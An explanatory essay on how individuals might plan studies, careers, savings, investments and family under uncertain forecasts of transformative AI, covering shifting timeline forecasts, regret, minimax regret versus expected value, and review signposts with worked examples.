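Gleave, who is saving more because he fears AI will take his job, invests about half his money in global index funds and has a large stake in companies that supply AI. The Greek site imerazante.gr lists his AI investments as CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power, the memory makers Micron and SK Hynix, and a semiconductor fund. He holds these investments as a hedge, reasoning that if AI proves less important than he thinks, he will lose money on them but have many more years of pay to make up for it.

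His choice resembles the last row of the earlier table, except that he has bought suppliers rather than the companies that build AI models, so he doesn't need to guess which model wins. But he does need AI companies to keep buying chips and computing power, and a glut of data centres would hurt most of his AI holdings at once. His plan would suit a retired person poorly, since it depends on having years of work ahead if AI develops slowly.

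Index funds are already heavily invested in AI companies. Gioino reports that AI-driven companies make up over a third of the S&P 500, and that the ten largest mutual funds in American workplace pensions hold an average of 38% in technology and communications. If a third of Gleave's index funds is in AI companies, his total exposure to AI is about two-thirds.

The same overlap also affects the first example. If AI shares make up a third of the index fund, the fund can double in the fast future only if the other two-thirds lose half their value. A worker who owns the fund therefore already has a hedge, without choosing any shares. Selling the AI part and keeping the rest would leave her with 1,125 in the slow future and 250 in the fast one.

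### Whether it is wrong to own AI companies

Some people who fear AI don't want to fund it. Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of extinction at 99.9%, refuses to invest directly in laboratories that develop advanced AI, imerazante.gr reports. Buying an existing share gives the company no money, but it can help by raising the share price. A higher price makes it cheaper for the company to raise money and to hire, since technology companies often pay staff partly in new shares.

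For a small investor this effect is negligible. A $5,000 stake in a company worth $3 trillion is less than two parts in a billion of it. Mowshowitz argued in the LessWrong discussion that Microsoft and Google already have all the money they want for AI, so her purchase wouldn't change what they spend. He was more worried about buying stakes in private developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where new money might matter. Other participants accepted that a billionaire should think harder about this effect than a 28-year-old. Someone who believes it is wrong to profit from a dangerous product will still object to the investment, however small her part in it.

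Habryka worried instead that owning AI shares makes it harder to think clearly about whether to slow AI down. The worker with 100 in AI shares still has a financial reason to prefer slow AI, since she ends up with 1,050 if AI is slow and 700 if it is fast. If she owned more than about 178 in shares, she would gain more from fast AI than she would lose in wages. Employees with large stakes may be far above that threshold. Habryka had urged friends at AI companies to get rid of their shares, and had considered a fund that would buy shares from safety researchers so that they could raise an alarm without losing their savings. Such a fund would be hard to run because companies often forbid employees to hedge their shares.

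### Investing in order to give

A donor can buy AI shares so that she has more to give if AI advances fast. Suppose the chance of fast AI is one in seven, and she thinks a dollar does three times as much good in that future as in a slow one. On average, $100 invested in AI shares does as much good as $257 given in the slow future, compared with $171 for $100 invested in the index fund. Giving now is better if a dollar today does more than 2.57 times as much good as a dollar in the slow future.

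Many people who work on AI risk think it does. The gains might also arrive too late, if developers make the important decisions before investors notice how fast AI is advancing. But share prices respond to expectations, so they could rise years before AI replaces most workers.

She also needs something worth buying at that point. Participants in the LessWrong discussion suggested lobbying, supporting sympathetic politicians, and paying top AI researchers to work on something else. They doubted that paying researchers would work, because those who are already rich may care more about glory than money. They also had doubts about driving up the price of scarce materials, because high prices encourage new supply. A donor has little reason to wait if she can't name a use for the money in 2030 but knows a good organisation that is short of funds today.

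## What it costs to act on a date that proves wrong

How much a person loses by acting on a wrong date depends on whether AI comes later or earlier than they expected, and on what they did because of that date. A worker who buys AI shares can sell them the next morning if she changes her mind, but a student who gives up a place at medical school has to apply again and may not get in.

### Too early and too late

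A person can rearrange her life because she expects transformative AI soon and find that it takes decades to arrive, or carry on as normal and find that it arrives in three years.

| | She acts on a short timeline, but change is slow | She carries on as normal, but change is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Study | The degree or professional place, and the higher pay it would have brought | Fees, years of pay, and debts she must repay without the salary she expected |
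| Work | Progress in a career she wrongly thought was doomed | The last years in which firms hired beginners, and a chance to influence how AI turns out |
| Savings | Decades of growth on money she spent | Money she can't reach when her wages stop, or pleasures she put off for a retirement that never came |
| Family | Children she postponed, or years away from a partner | Time with relatives that she had expected to have later |

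In decision theory, "regret" is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result that was available, given what actually happened. The student in the earlier example has two years of college left and could earn $40,000 a year without the degree or $70,000 with it. If she finishes and paid work ends in 2030, her regret is $20,000. If she leaves college and then works until the end of 2066, her regret is $1.06 million.

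Medical school shows the same imbalance. Suppose the degree raises earnings by $140,000 a year. At 3% interest, a student who trains loses about $390,000 in present value if that premium ends the day she qualifies, while one who gives up her place loses about $2 million if it lasts her whole career.

These sums make carrying on as normal look safer than it is. The student who gave up her place still has a job that pays $60,000, while the new doctor may have no wages and a debt of $200,000, so each dollar lost matters much more to the doctor. The sums also leave out how likely each outcome is.

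### How far the dates have moved

Nikola Jurković, the Harvard alumnus who argued that every year in college shortens a short career, has changed his forecast several times. In *College life with short AGI timelines*, he recalls that his median for AGI was 20 years away when he started university, three years away in his final year, and five years away by the time he wrote. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, he told readers how to plan for AGI by the end of 2027. In February 2026 he added a note moving his median to the end of 2029, because his predictions for 2025 had been "a bit too bullish" and AI's progress had affected research and adoption less than he expected. He judged those predictions fairly well calibrated overall and still stands by most of his advice. But the two years he added to his forecast are enough for a student halfway through college to finish her degree.

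The AI Futures Project has published a longer record. The table gives two members' median dates for AGI, taken from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When they made the forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
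| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

A student who started college in 2021 and trusted Lifland's forecast would have expected almost a full career before AGI. By the time she graduated in 2025, his median forecast for AGI was only six years away.

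On 16 August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that better methods had made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing, and the group moved its dates sharply earlier. Lifland and colleagues admit that even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up from AI by November. This could have been chance, but they suspect that the model was wrong and haven't settled on why.

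Several newspapers reported the group's move to later dates in January 2026 as a retreat from a confident prediction of 2027. The group replied that 2027 had only ever been the single most likely year, and that it had never been confident in it. Anyone who left college because AGI was "due" in 2027 was relying on a claim the forecasters hadn't made. Someone who took the January headlines to mean it was safe to start seven years of training would have seen the same people move their dates about a year and a half earlier by April, and sharply earlier again in November. Forecasters can reasonably change their minds when new evidence appears, but some plans can't be revised each time they do.

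### Who has been right so far

In August 2025, Benjamin Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most forecasters on the same panel, yet AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd also describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. AI company leaders' forecasts were more accurate, if "in six months" is taken to mean "in six to 18 months".

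Some forecasts were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. Respondents expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual figure was 40.7%. They expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. These respondents were forecasting only a year ahead, which may be why they did so much better than the researchers who were asked about famous mathematical problems.

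Geoffrey Hinton made the opposite mistake in 2016, when he predicted that radiologists would stop reading scans within about five years. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he gave two reasons why this had not happened. When AI made scans cheaper to read, hospitals did more of them. He had also based his picture of the job on a former student who disliked people and spent all his time interpreting scans, whereas other radiologists do much more. Hinton was partly right about the technology, since he counts about a hundred federally approved AI systems that interpret scans. But the profession still exists, and a student who ignored him and started medical school in 2016 could have qualified as a radiologist by about 2025.

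His mistake fits a wider pattern. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly come true, but asks where the growth and job losses are. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on total employment or output so far, as he and most other forecasters expected.

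This record gives only weak support to either side. People who expected rapid progress were right about what AI would be able to do, but a student deciding whether to train needs to know what will happen to pay. Those who expected little disruption have been right about pay for 18 months, but that may not hold for the next five years. If AI's share of a job grows eightfold a year, as in Todd's earlier example, employment can look normal until shortly before it falls. Nobody can yet check whether a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2032 is right.

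There is better evidence that people are overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. When asked what share of contestants the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest, readers gave ranges so narrow and so far apart that no result could have fallen within more than half of them. Anyone could have answered "0 to 100%". Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, among both sceptics and believers. The student with the place at medical school should probably be less confident if she is 90% sure that AGI will arrive before 2032.

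### What she can take back

Portfolio changes are the easiest to undo. The worker can move from AI shares to an index fund in minutes, though she may owe tax and won't recover her losses if the shares have fallen.

A leave of absence is mostly reversible. In the earlier example, a year away cost the student $30,000, assuming the university kept her place and she went back.

If she withdraws from her degree, she can only partly undo the decision. Suppose she works for five years at $40,000, then returns and finishes her last two years. By the end of 2066 she has earned $150,000 less than if she had finished first. If she never returns, she has earned $1.06 million less. With an even chance of returning, her average loss is about $600,000, before counting fees. Each ten-percentage-point fall in the chance that she returns costs her about $91,000, roughly the same as returning three years later.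 It therefore matters whether she would go back at 27, when she might have rent to pay and a child to look after. A commenter in *Arguments for and against me dropping out* calls a respectable degree "a pretty good insurance policy" against longer timelines, partly because it gives students access to employers' usual recruitment.

A place at medical school is hard to recover. If a student gives one up at 22 because she expects transformative AI soon, and gets another at 32, she has ten fewer years to earn a doctor's pay. The opposite mistake, enrolling because she expects AI to arrive later than it does, can leave her with large student debts, which are also hard to escape.

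Skipping early years of saving is expensive because money saved early has the most time to grow. Suppose a woman would normally save $5,000 at the end of each year from age 25 to 34, but instead spends the money because she expects AGI to make savings irrelevant. At a 5% return after inflation, her savings would have grown to about $63,000 by her 35th birthday and $272,000 by her 65th. To make up the difference, she would have to save an extra $4,100 a year for the 30 years after she turns 35.

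Making up the shortfall would cost her much less if she noticed her mistake sooner. If she started saving again at 28, the three missed payments would leave her $96,000 short at 65, and she could make that up by saving an extra $2,000 a year for ten years. The $272,000 is not a pure loss either, since she had an extra $50,000 to spend between the ages of 25 and 34 and presumably enjoyed spending it.

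Putting off having children may be the hardest decision to reverse. A couple who wait ten years for the future to become clearer may find that they can no longer have a child.

### People who changed their plans

Jurković is mostly satisfied with how he adapted. At Harvard he avoided time-consuming courses and designed his own degree, which he estimates gave him hundreds of extra hours for AI safety. He thinks he "overcorrected by a bit", because his work now needs more statistics than he learned. That mistake is easy to correct, since he can still study statistics. He would probably have left Harvard by his third year if he had not needed a degree to stay in the United States as a foreign student.

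Jurković counted about ten students in Boston who had dropped out or taken leave over three years because of AGI, too few to show how students who leave usually fare. When friends asked him whether to leave, he replied, "Drop out to do what?" He encouraged those who had a full-time job in AI safety, but was hesitant about those who planned to study alone and look for work, because they could do that while enrolled.

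Alice Blair left MIT for fear of AGI and took a job at the Center for AI Safety. If her classmates all graduate safely in 2027, she will still have that job, but someone who left with the same fear and no job would have much more to regret. In *less wronger numb89's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, one person warns against leaving university because of "AI 2027" and regretting it later. Another had dropped out and didn't regret it.

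Other people are glad that a short timeline made them stop putting things off. In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, one person who saw a decent chance of dying within ten years got back together with a partner of about ten years, learned to build new software and gave more to charity. Another asked out their crushes and says it worked out well. A third, who had endured a much lower quality of life to retire early, now spends more. These people will have lost little if AGI comes late, because most of what they did would have been worth doing anyway.

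A young doctor in India, writing in the same thread, plans for slow change despite thinking it less likely than not. The doctor expects AGI either to fix everything or to kill everyone, and can't affect which. Preparation helps only if change is slow, so the doctor is saving, hopes to emigrate to a richer country, and won't start specialist training that takes more than ten years. The doctor also intends to marry and have children.

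Some people describe greater sacrifices. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, a parent says they have put off having a second child since 2020, although both parents really want one. They also spend two-thirds of their time working in San Francisco while their family lives in Boston, and would probably have settled in Boston if they still held their 2019 timeline of 30 years. If AGI takes another 20 years, they will have given up that time with their family because of a wrong forecast.

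These stories come from people who chose to write on forums about AI, so we can't tell from them how common regret or satisfaction is. People can already regret having moved too early, but because AGI hasn't arrived, nobody can yet look back and regret having carried on as normal until it did. The closest example is a regret based on a forecast. In early 2024, a commenter on *No one in my org puts money in their pension* regretted every payment into their retirement fund, mainly because of a new Google model, but almost three years later a pension still looks useful.

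That post also describes a parallel from January 2020, when a government economist told colleagues in a London pub that people were overreacting to a virus in China. A few weeks later, the writer rolled their eyes at a housemate who was stockpiling soup. The housemate would have wasted little money if the virus had faded away, but abandoning a degree over a forecast that proves wrong is a larger loss.

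### Burnout, relationships and judgement

Believing in a short timeline can also do harm before anyone knows whether it is right. One person in the thread on shorter timelines compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis and sought counselling. Another person's insomnia was worse for months. The pension post describes a doctoral student in machine learning who felt lonely and was convinced that AI would kill him. The writer wondered whether lockdown was making his anxiety worse. A year later the student still expected AI to kill him, but he had quit the PhD and felt much better.

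Rodriguez (2026) interviewed Spencer Greenberg, founder of ClearerThinking.org, about his team's survey of roughly 80 people who work on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. According to Halle, who has moved into AI safety work, 68% of respondents had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Without a comparison group, we can't tell from these figures whether AI timelines were to blame. Some respondents found that starting practical work made them less anxious. Greenberg argues that fear prepares people for short bursts of action, and that living with it for years damages their health, judgement and work. He points out that even athletes who care only about winning the Olympics take days off.

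In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, Anna Salamon describes skipping sleep, running up debts and giving up exercise as borrowing from the future. Someone with five hours to solve a problem might sensibly skip sleep, but someone with a year would get less done by doing so. She says such sacrifices make sense only if a person knows how to solve the problem, and she doubts anyone knows well enough how to solve AI risk. She therefore thinks most people would help more by building general abilities, even if they had only five years.

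Salamon contrasts this borrowing with a "wake-up call", after which people see friends now instead of later, face small conflicts and try new things. Her distinction helps explain why one person's relationship recovered while another's family lives on the other side of the country. She is especially worried about people who set aside their hopes for love or children, because she thinks doing so damages their ability to care about anything. She says this is the hardest of her opinions to justify, and it rests partly on her own experience.

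Urgency can also distort the decision. A reader of Salamon's essay admitted to being drawn to emergencies because every move feels forced and there are no hard trade-offs to weigh. A student who feels this way may think she has to drop out of university, when she could take a leave of absence, look for a job first or finish her degree. Jurković tells readers not to neglect their health even if they expect AGI in three years. In *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, the writer copes with short timelines by protecting unhurried time, such as Sunday mornings in bed with three cups of coffee.

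*Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that people who are preoccupied with doom should seriously reconsider if 2028 arrives and the situation feels much as it does today. Its author finds it hard to define "much as it does today", which makes it easy to keep putting off the reconsideration for another year. A student could make it harder to put off by writing down now what would change her mind, such as firms in her field still hiring beginners in 2029.

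## Ways to choose when the date is unknown

Someone who writes down in 2027 what would change her mind in 2029 still needs a plan for the two years in between. Decision theory offers several rules for choosing one. Only some require a probability for each possible arrival date of transformative AI, and the rules can lead to different plans.

### Three rules applied to one table

The table compares three plans for a student with two years of college left. If she carries on as normal, she finishes her degree and saves as people her age usually do. If she plans only for transformative AI arriving soon, she leaves college, takes whatever AI work she can get and keeps no savings. In the mixed plan, she finishes her degree, spends her summers on internships, builds an emergency fund and holds some AI shares. The scores for how well her life goes are invented, and each averages over the good and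 bad ways AI could turn out.

| Plan | Transformative AI in 3 years | In 10–15 years | Not within her working life | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as normal | 4 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Commit fully to the short date | 7 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Mixed plan | 6 | 7 | 8 | 2 |

If AI arrives in three years, the best plan scores 7 and carrying on scores 4, so her regret from carrying on is 3. Under the minimax regret rule, which goes back to Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), she would choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the mixed plan, however likely each date is. Britain's electricity grid operator uses the same rule, which it calls "least worst regret", to help decide which network projects to start each year.

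Expected value does need probabilities. She multiplies each score by the chance of that date and adds up the results.

| Chance of each date, in the same order | Carry on | Commit fully | Mixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 30% | **7.0** | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 6.0 | 5.4 | **6.6** |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 4.5 | **6.6** | 6.2 |

If she splits the remaining probability equally between the two later columns, carrying on is best when the chance of AI in three years is below 43%, the mixed plan is best between 43% and 82%, and full commitment is best above 82%.

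The third rule is to choose a robust strategy. RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book on long-term planning, defines a robust strategy as one that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. The student can apply this rule by setting a minimum score that a plan must reach in every future. If the minimum is 5, only the mixed plan qualifies. If it is 4, carrying on also qualifies, and she needs another way to choose between them.

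Robust decision making also involves looking for conditions under which the favoured plan fails. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes using computers to test strategies against a huge number of possible futures. A student can do a little of this by hand. The mixed plan assumes that she can combine a degree, internships and saving without doing all of them badly. If the strain lowered its scores to 4, 5 and 6, its largest regret would be 4, and minimax regret would favour carrying on. It would also favour carrying on if that option scored more than 5 when AI arrives in three years, perhaps because her degree already leads to work that AI does poorly.

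Robustness doesn't suit everyone. RAND gives the example of entrepreneurs who will risk a great deal for great wealth and see failure as missing a brief opportunity. A founder like that might knowingly choose full commitment, even though it has the worst score in the table.

### Where each rule can mislead

Regret depends on which options the student lists, so adding one she rejects can change her choice among the others. Suppose she adds medical school, with scores of 1, 6 and 12. Its largest regret is 6, so she rejects it. But the best score in the last column is now 12, which raises the mixed plan's largest regret from 2 to 4. She therefore switches from the mixed plan to carrying on, whose largest regret is still 3.

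Anyone who wants a particular answer can exploit this. A student looking for an excuse to drop out could add a wild gamble on AI shares that scores 16 if AI arrives in three years and 0 otherwise. Full commitment would then have the lowest maximum regret, at 9, compared with 10 for the mixed plan and 12 for carrying on. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, warn that companies competing for public projects could manipulate a planner in the same way. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a regret-based rule avoids this problem only if it is equivalent to maximising expected value under some set of probabilities. Without probabilities, the student can still limit the damage by listing only plans she would seriously consider, then checking whether her choice changes when she deletes the ones she has rejected.

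Worst-case rules also ignore how likely the worst case is. If the chance of AI in three years were 1%, with the rest split equally, carrying on would have an expected value of 8.95 and the mixed plan 7.49, but minimax regret would still favour the mixed plan. RAND notes that Savage saw minimax regret as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about their probabilities and know that some plan keeps the largest loss acceptably small. That does not describe someone who has good reason to think a date very unlikely.

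If she deletes the three-year column because it seems implausible, she is already using a crude form of probability. Anderson and Zachary argue that minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. For a single choice of amount, such as how much to save, their mathematics implies that at most two scenarios usually determine the answer, no matter how many she lists.

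One clear advantage of minimax regret over choosing the plan with the best worst outcome is that small differences between plans in a disastrous scenario are less likely to decide the choice. Suppose she adds a column in which a catastrophe kills everyone, and scores it 1.0 for carrying on, 1.2 for full commitment and 1.1 for the mixed plan, because she enjoys the remaining time slightly more if she has left college. Full commitment now has the best worst outcome, so a difference of 0.1 would decide her career. The regrets in that column are at most 0.2, so minimax regret still favours the mixed plan.

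Expected value has the opposite weakness, since it relies entirely on probabilities that may be guesses. With chances of 40%, 30% and 30%, carrying on has the highest expected value. RAND suggests asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. Here a small change is enough. If she moves slightly more than ten percentage points from the last column to the middle one, the mixed plan has the highest expected value, and few people know their own forecast that precisely.

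However, the two plans are so close at that point that choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference. Misplaced confidence is a more serious danger. Whatever the true probabilities are, the mixed plan's expected value is never more than 2 points below that of the best plan, while full commitment can fall 8 points short. A person who trusts her probabilities to within ten or twenty points should probably use expected value. By that rule, someone with a timeline as broad as Ord's, which gives about a 10% chance of arrival within three years, would carry on. For someone who has no idea whether that chance is 20% or 80%, the mixed plan is a better choice.

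### Todd's preparation list in four worlds

*How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (Todd, 2024) contains the best-known list of steps for a mixed plan. Todd intends the steps to be useful even if AGI is not imminent. That would make them robust to uncertainty about the date, but some could still be useless in some of the four worlds that might follow.

| Item | Slow change | Abundance widely shared | Wages collapse | Catastrophe |
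|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | Help | Buy extras | Help most, if the law protects property | No help |
| Skills AI makes more valuable | Help | Little use for pay | Help until wages fall | No help |
| A network of informed people | Helps | Good company | Helps | Good company beforehand |
| Citizenship of a country rich in AI | Helps if she wants to live there | Helps if only citizens share the gains | Helps if the country pays some transfers | No help |
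| Resilience | Helps | Helps | Helps | Better years beforehand |
| Time-sensitive goals first | Costly if she puts off children | Little lost | Helps if she earns or emigrates sooner | Helps if she did what she most wanted |

Only friendships and good health help in all four, and in a catastrophe they help only by making the years before it better.

In the Future of Life Institute's August 2025 podcast *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*, Todd argued for saving because spending too much is the greater risk. Spending 20% more each year for five years might buy him an extra holiday, but someone who spends everything and is wrong about AGI has no pension. He cited Merton's portfolio problem, a standard model of saving and investing, and said that even a large chance of money becoming useless justifies spending only 1% or 2% more. The two-period example of saving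 gave a much less cautious answer for a young worker who fears extinction, so his figure can't hold for everyone. John-Clark Levin, in *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, prefers spending now to saving for decades ahead. Of the saving advice here, keeping an emergency fund depends on the fewest assumptions.

Todd advises choosing skills either as close to AI as possible, meaning improving AI systems or putting them to use, or as far from it as possible. The latter are skills for vague, long-running work, such as management and starting companies, or for work in which people value the relationship. He expects some of these skills to lose their value eventually, so the aim is to stay ahead of automation, earn well and save the money. He suggests that many people might for a while do physical factory work directed by an AI. His interviewer, Gus Docker, pointed out that recordings of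 their movements could train the robots that replace them. Skills of this kind are useful for getting through a transition, so the ones a person can learn quickly are better choices.

Networks are valuable because a well-informed friend can say whether a new model is as good as its maker claims. Todd's example is Covid-19, which he heard about early enough to move to the countryside before London locked down. He had a much more pleasant year as a result, but he wishes 80,000 Hours had published its pandemic advice a week earlier. Docker also learned of the virus early but found nothing useful to do with the knowledge. If the student's friends all work in AI and share one forecast, any mistake in it will mislead them all, so she should keep in touch with a few people who expect slow change.

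Citizenship is less robust than it looks. Todd thinks someone who enters the United States on a work visa could apply after five to seven years if everything goes well. A person who moved in 2027 would apply in 2032 at the earliest, which is too late if AI arrives in three years, unless she can stay as a worker in the meantime. The benefit also depends on the government sharing AI's gains with citizens but not with other people. Todd isn't moving there himself because he considers the personal sacrifice too great. The case is much stronger for someone who can claim a second passport through a parent, which takes some paperwork.

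The easier ways to build resilience are exercise, time with friends, a therapist or coach if that helps, and less news. Todd suggests reading roughly five good sources in one sitting, once a day or once a week. After Russia invaded Ukraine, he followed a forecast of the chance of a nuclear strike on London so that he could ignore most of the headlines. Living outside a city is harder. It might protect a family during a pandemic or war, but in every other case it could mean losing jobs and friends.

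*When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters?* recommends a sensible limit of about a week and a few hundred pounds, spent on cheap precautions that would help in many survivable disasters, such as a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic. Supplies matter only in disasters of this kind, since they are pointless if everyone dies and unnecessary if life continues as normal.

Todd's last item is to do time-sensitive things first and put off whatever AI will soon do much better. He chose to write about AI before effective altruism because he could still write about effective altruism later if AI turned out to be slow. This is good advice when waiting does little harm. He also applies it, with some hesitation, to people who don't mind whether they start a family now or in five years. But waiting to start a family is hard to reverse, so most couples who wait are betting that transformative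 AI will arrive soon.

Nobody has the time or money for the whole list, and minimax regret can give odd results when a person judges the items one at a time, so it makes more sense to compare whole plans. Suppose there are two precautions, and each loses 3 points if AI turns out to be harmless and prevents a loss of 4 points otherwise. Considered alone, each is worth taking, because the largest regret is 3 with it and 4 without it. Considered together, the largest regret is 8 with neither precaution, 4 with one and 6 with both, so taking only one keeps the largest regret lowest.

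### Setting review points in advance

A plan can also be robust because it adapts to new information. RAND describes a planning method that combines actions to shape the future, hedges against bad outcomes, and "signposts", which are observations that indicate the plan should change. Businesses do something similar when they launch a product in one town and expand only if it sells.

The earlier table shows how much a signpost can matter. The student starts with a 40% chance that transformative AI is three years away, a 30% chance that it is 10–15 years away and a 30% chance that it won't arrive in her working life. These chances make carrying on and the mixed plan almost equal. OpenAI's agents complete 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026, and she decides to check whether they complete at least 80% a year later. She guesses that the chance of this is 90% in the first case,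 40% in the second and 20% in the third.

If the figure reaches 80%, her probabilities become 67%, 22% and 11%, and the mixed plan scores 6.4, full commitment 5.8 and carrying on 5.6. If it doesn't, her probabilities become 9%, 39% and 52%, and carrying on wins by 8.7 to 7.4. This one observation turns a near tie into a clear choice, though even rapid progress doesn't justify full commitment. The observation is useful only if she can still switch plans at the review.

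The table lists what different people might check once a year. The thresholds are examples, and each person should set her own before she knows the result.

| Who is checking | What she checks | What would justify a change |
|---|---|---|
| A PhD student in computing | The share of day-long research tasks that agents complete unaided | It passes 80% and she has a good job offer, so she takes a leave of absence |
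| A college student | How many of last year's graduates from her course found relevant work within six months | It falls below half two years running, so she changes subject or looks for a different first job |
| A medical student | Whether AI may prescribe for common illnesses without a doctor's name on the prescription | Several states allow it, so she reconsiders before borrowing for another year |
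| An investor | How much of her pay and savings depends on AI companies | She joins an AI company, loses her job, or finds that AI shares exceed a limit she set, so she sells some |

The investor's list includes share prices only where they push her past her own limit. A fall in AI shares might mean that AI is slowing or only that investors paid too much, and she can't easily tell which.

She also needs to know which signs would suggest that AI is taking longer than expected. Todd argued on the podcast that if AI does not start rapidly improving itself within about seven years, it will probably take much longer, because computing power and the number of researchers can't keep growing at their current rate much beyond 2028 to 2032. He estimated that AI data centres would use about 4% of US electricity in 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40%. If that growth slows and people still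 do most AI research in 2032, she would have good reason to return to a normal plan.

A review point should be tied to something that matters to the decision, not to a product name. Todd expected GPT-6 in about 2028, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A student who had planned to leave college when GPT-6 came out would have left about two years earlier than expected.

Setting fixed dates to review the plan also helps. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts in both directions within a year, and a student who reconsidered her degree each time would have made little progress. The best time for a review is a few weeks before the next fees are due. For a step that is hard to reverse, she could require two kinds of evidence, such as better AI and fewer jobs in her field. RAND warns that people sometimes pretend to be flexible to put off a hard choice. A review is only useful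 if she has already written down what she will do if it finds that evidence for a change.

### How circumstances change the answer

The same forecast can support different plans for people in different situations. The next table gives invented scores for three people, with the dates in the same order as before. The first person appears twice, once with debt and once without.

| Person | Carry on | Mixed plan | Commit fully | Minimax regret | Expected value at 40%, 30%, 30% |
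|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22-year-old with a medical school place, borrowing | 1, 6, 12 | 6, 7, 8 | 5, 3, 2 | Mixed plan | Mixed plan |
| The same person, with family paying | 3, 7, 12 | 6, 7, 8 | 5, 3, 2 | Carry on | Tie between carrying on and the mixed plan |
| 38-year-old bookkeeper in Lagos | 1, 6, 8 | 4, 6, 7 | 4, 2, 0 | Mixed plan | Mixed plan |
| 59-year-old accountant in Ohio | 8, 9, 9 | 8, 8, 8 | 7, 5, 4 | Carry on | Carry on |

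For the 22-year-old, carrying on means medical school, and the mixed plan is a two-year nursing course followed by work and saving. She has no dependants and decades to recover from a mistake, but a $200,000 debt would be very hard to repay if AI arrived before she qualified. If her family pays, minimax regret favours medical school, and medical school and nursing no longer differ in expected value.

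Full commitment scores badly for her because she has never enjoyed programming and has no job offer. If she had a talent for it and an offer from an AI company that would train her, full commitment might score 9, 7 and 5. It would then have a higher expected value than the mixed plan (7.2 to 6.9), even when she has to borrow for medical school, although the mixed plan would still have the lowest maximum regret. Her aptitude could matter as much as her forecast.

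The bookkeeper has two children, supports her mother and has six weeks' expenses in the bank. Software could take over much of her work, and her government may have little AI income to share. Her mixed plan is to keep her job, build a larger emergency fund, move towards work that involves meeting clients, and put a little money into foreign shares. She should prefer this plan to carrying on as she is if the chance of AI in three years is above about 14%, compared with 43% for the college student. Full commitment would mean quitting her job and spending everything on trying to emigrate. That is too risky for her, because her children would suffer too if it failed.

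The accountant has paid off her house, has $1.2 million in retirement savings and plans to stop work at 66. If transformative AI arrives in 10–15 years, it will affect her investments but not her wages. If it arrives in three, she will lose a few years' pay but can live on what she has. She is unlikely to work long enough to make retraining worthwhile. Keeping her current plan is at least as good as the alternatives whenever AI arrives, so she can choose it without a decision rule or a forecast. She should still check how much of her retirement savings is in AI companies.
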